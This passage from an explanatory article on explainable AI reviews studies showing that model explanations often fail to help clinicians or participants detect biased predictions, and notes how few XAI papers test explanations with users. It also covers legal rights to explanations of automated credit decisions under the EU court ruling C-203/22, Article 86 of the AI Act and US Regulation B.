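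Even an explanation that exposes a model's bad reasons may not protect the people who use it. Michigan Engineering describes an experiment, published by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, in which 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants made diagnoses with and without an AI model's help. Some of the models were deliberately biased, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and their heatmaps marked parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without help. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw a biased model's predictions and by 9.1 points when they also saw the heatmaps, a difference small enough to be chance. Most clinicians couldn't use the heatmaps' clue that something was wrong.

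### Decisions that look fair

People often look at the reasons given for a decision to judge whether it was fair. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked participants to guess people's occupations from short biographies. They had a model's guess to help them, with an explanation that highlighted words in the biography.

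When the explanation highlighted words connected with gender, participants more often rejected guesses that fitted gender stereotypes. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they tended to accept the model's guesses, including its stereotyped mistakes. Participants reacted to whether the reasons looked respectable, and neither kind of explanation made them better at telling the model's right guesses from its wrong ones.

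"Income too low" is an acceptable reason for refusing a loan, so it would probably reassure a loan officer who would have objected to "wrong postcode". But people who control a model can manipulate its explanations to hide bias, so an acceptable explanation is poor evidence that a decision was fair, even if a well-known method produced it.

### How rarely researchers ask the users

Researchers could discover many of these problems by testing explanations on people before recommending them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched for such tests among 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 253 of these also contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method, and 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had run some kind of study with people.

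The true share of papers with user studies is probably higher than the keyword search found, because the search misses studies that describe their participants in other words, and not every paper that mentions interpretability claims to help a human reader. Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of conference papers found user studies in 11%. By either count, about 90% of papers or more contain no evidence from users.

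A user study that asks only whether people liked an explanation or trusted the model more may favour the most harmful explanations. Xu et al. and Cohen et al. learned more because they scored people's decisions separately for cases where the AI system was right and where it was wrong. Averaging over all cases would have hidden the harm in the skin experiment.

### What the law requires

The applicant may have a legal right to an explanation. The law where she lives determines whether the explanation has to be true or only has to make sense to her.

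A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, how it reached that result. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions, and in February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase means (case C-203/22).

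The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

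Under this ruling, an explanation must be both true and intelligible. A text generator that imitates loan officers wouldn't meet this requirement, because the reasons it gives aren't the principles the model applied. The Court also suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell a customer, "With an income of £45,000 you would have been approved." That explanation could be tested, but the ruling doesn't require anyone to test it, and the customer can't do so herself without access to the model.

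Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess whether people are creditworthy. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects someone to a similar degree. The person can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The word "clear" requires the explanation to be intelligible, but the article doesn't mention accuracy. One could argue that a false explanation is not meaningful, and courts will have to decide. The required explanation also covers the system's role in the decision, not how the system worked out its score. A bank might try to comply by stating that the score was the main factor, which would be true but would give the applicant almost no information.

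It isn't entirely clear when this right takes effect. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for Article 86. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, for most uses of this kind until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so on one reading it already applies. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A bank could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply, so an applicant can count on it only from December 2027.

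In the United States, Regulation B, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The regulation's sample form lists reasons to tick, including "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which is close to the bank's own wording.

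However, the official commentary requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A bank that ticked the income box when its model's decision was based on postcode would break this rule, even if the reason sounded sensible. The American rule is at least as strict about accuracy as the European ones. It requires less explanation, because the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even though the applicant can't learn from it how long she would need to stay at one address.

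The commentary also lets lenders choose between different methods of picking the main reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. Another compares them with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose she scores 10 points for income and 20 for credit history:

| Comparison group | Average for income | Average for credit history | Largest shortfall |
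|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 35 | 40 | Income (25 points) |
| Applicants who just passed | 28 | 45 | Credit history (25 points) |

Both factors counted against her, and a notice would probably list both. But which one it lists first depends on the lender's choice of comparison, much as SHAP's scores depend on what "revealing" a feature means.

This method suits a scorecard that adds up points. A neural network has no points to compare, so a lender that uses one may turn to LIME or SHAP. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American regulator, warned in a 2022 circular that such methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. A circular is only guidance, and the Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but a lender still can't meet the commentary's demand for accurate reasons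 without some way to check them.
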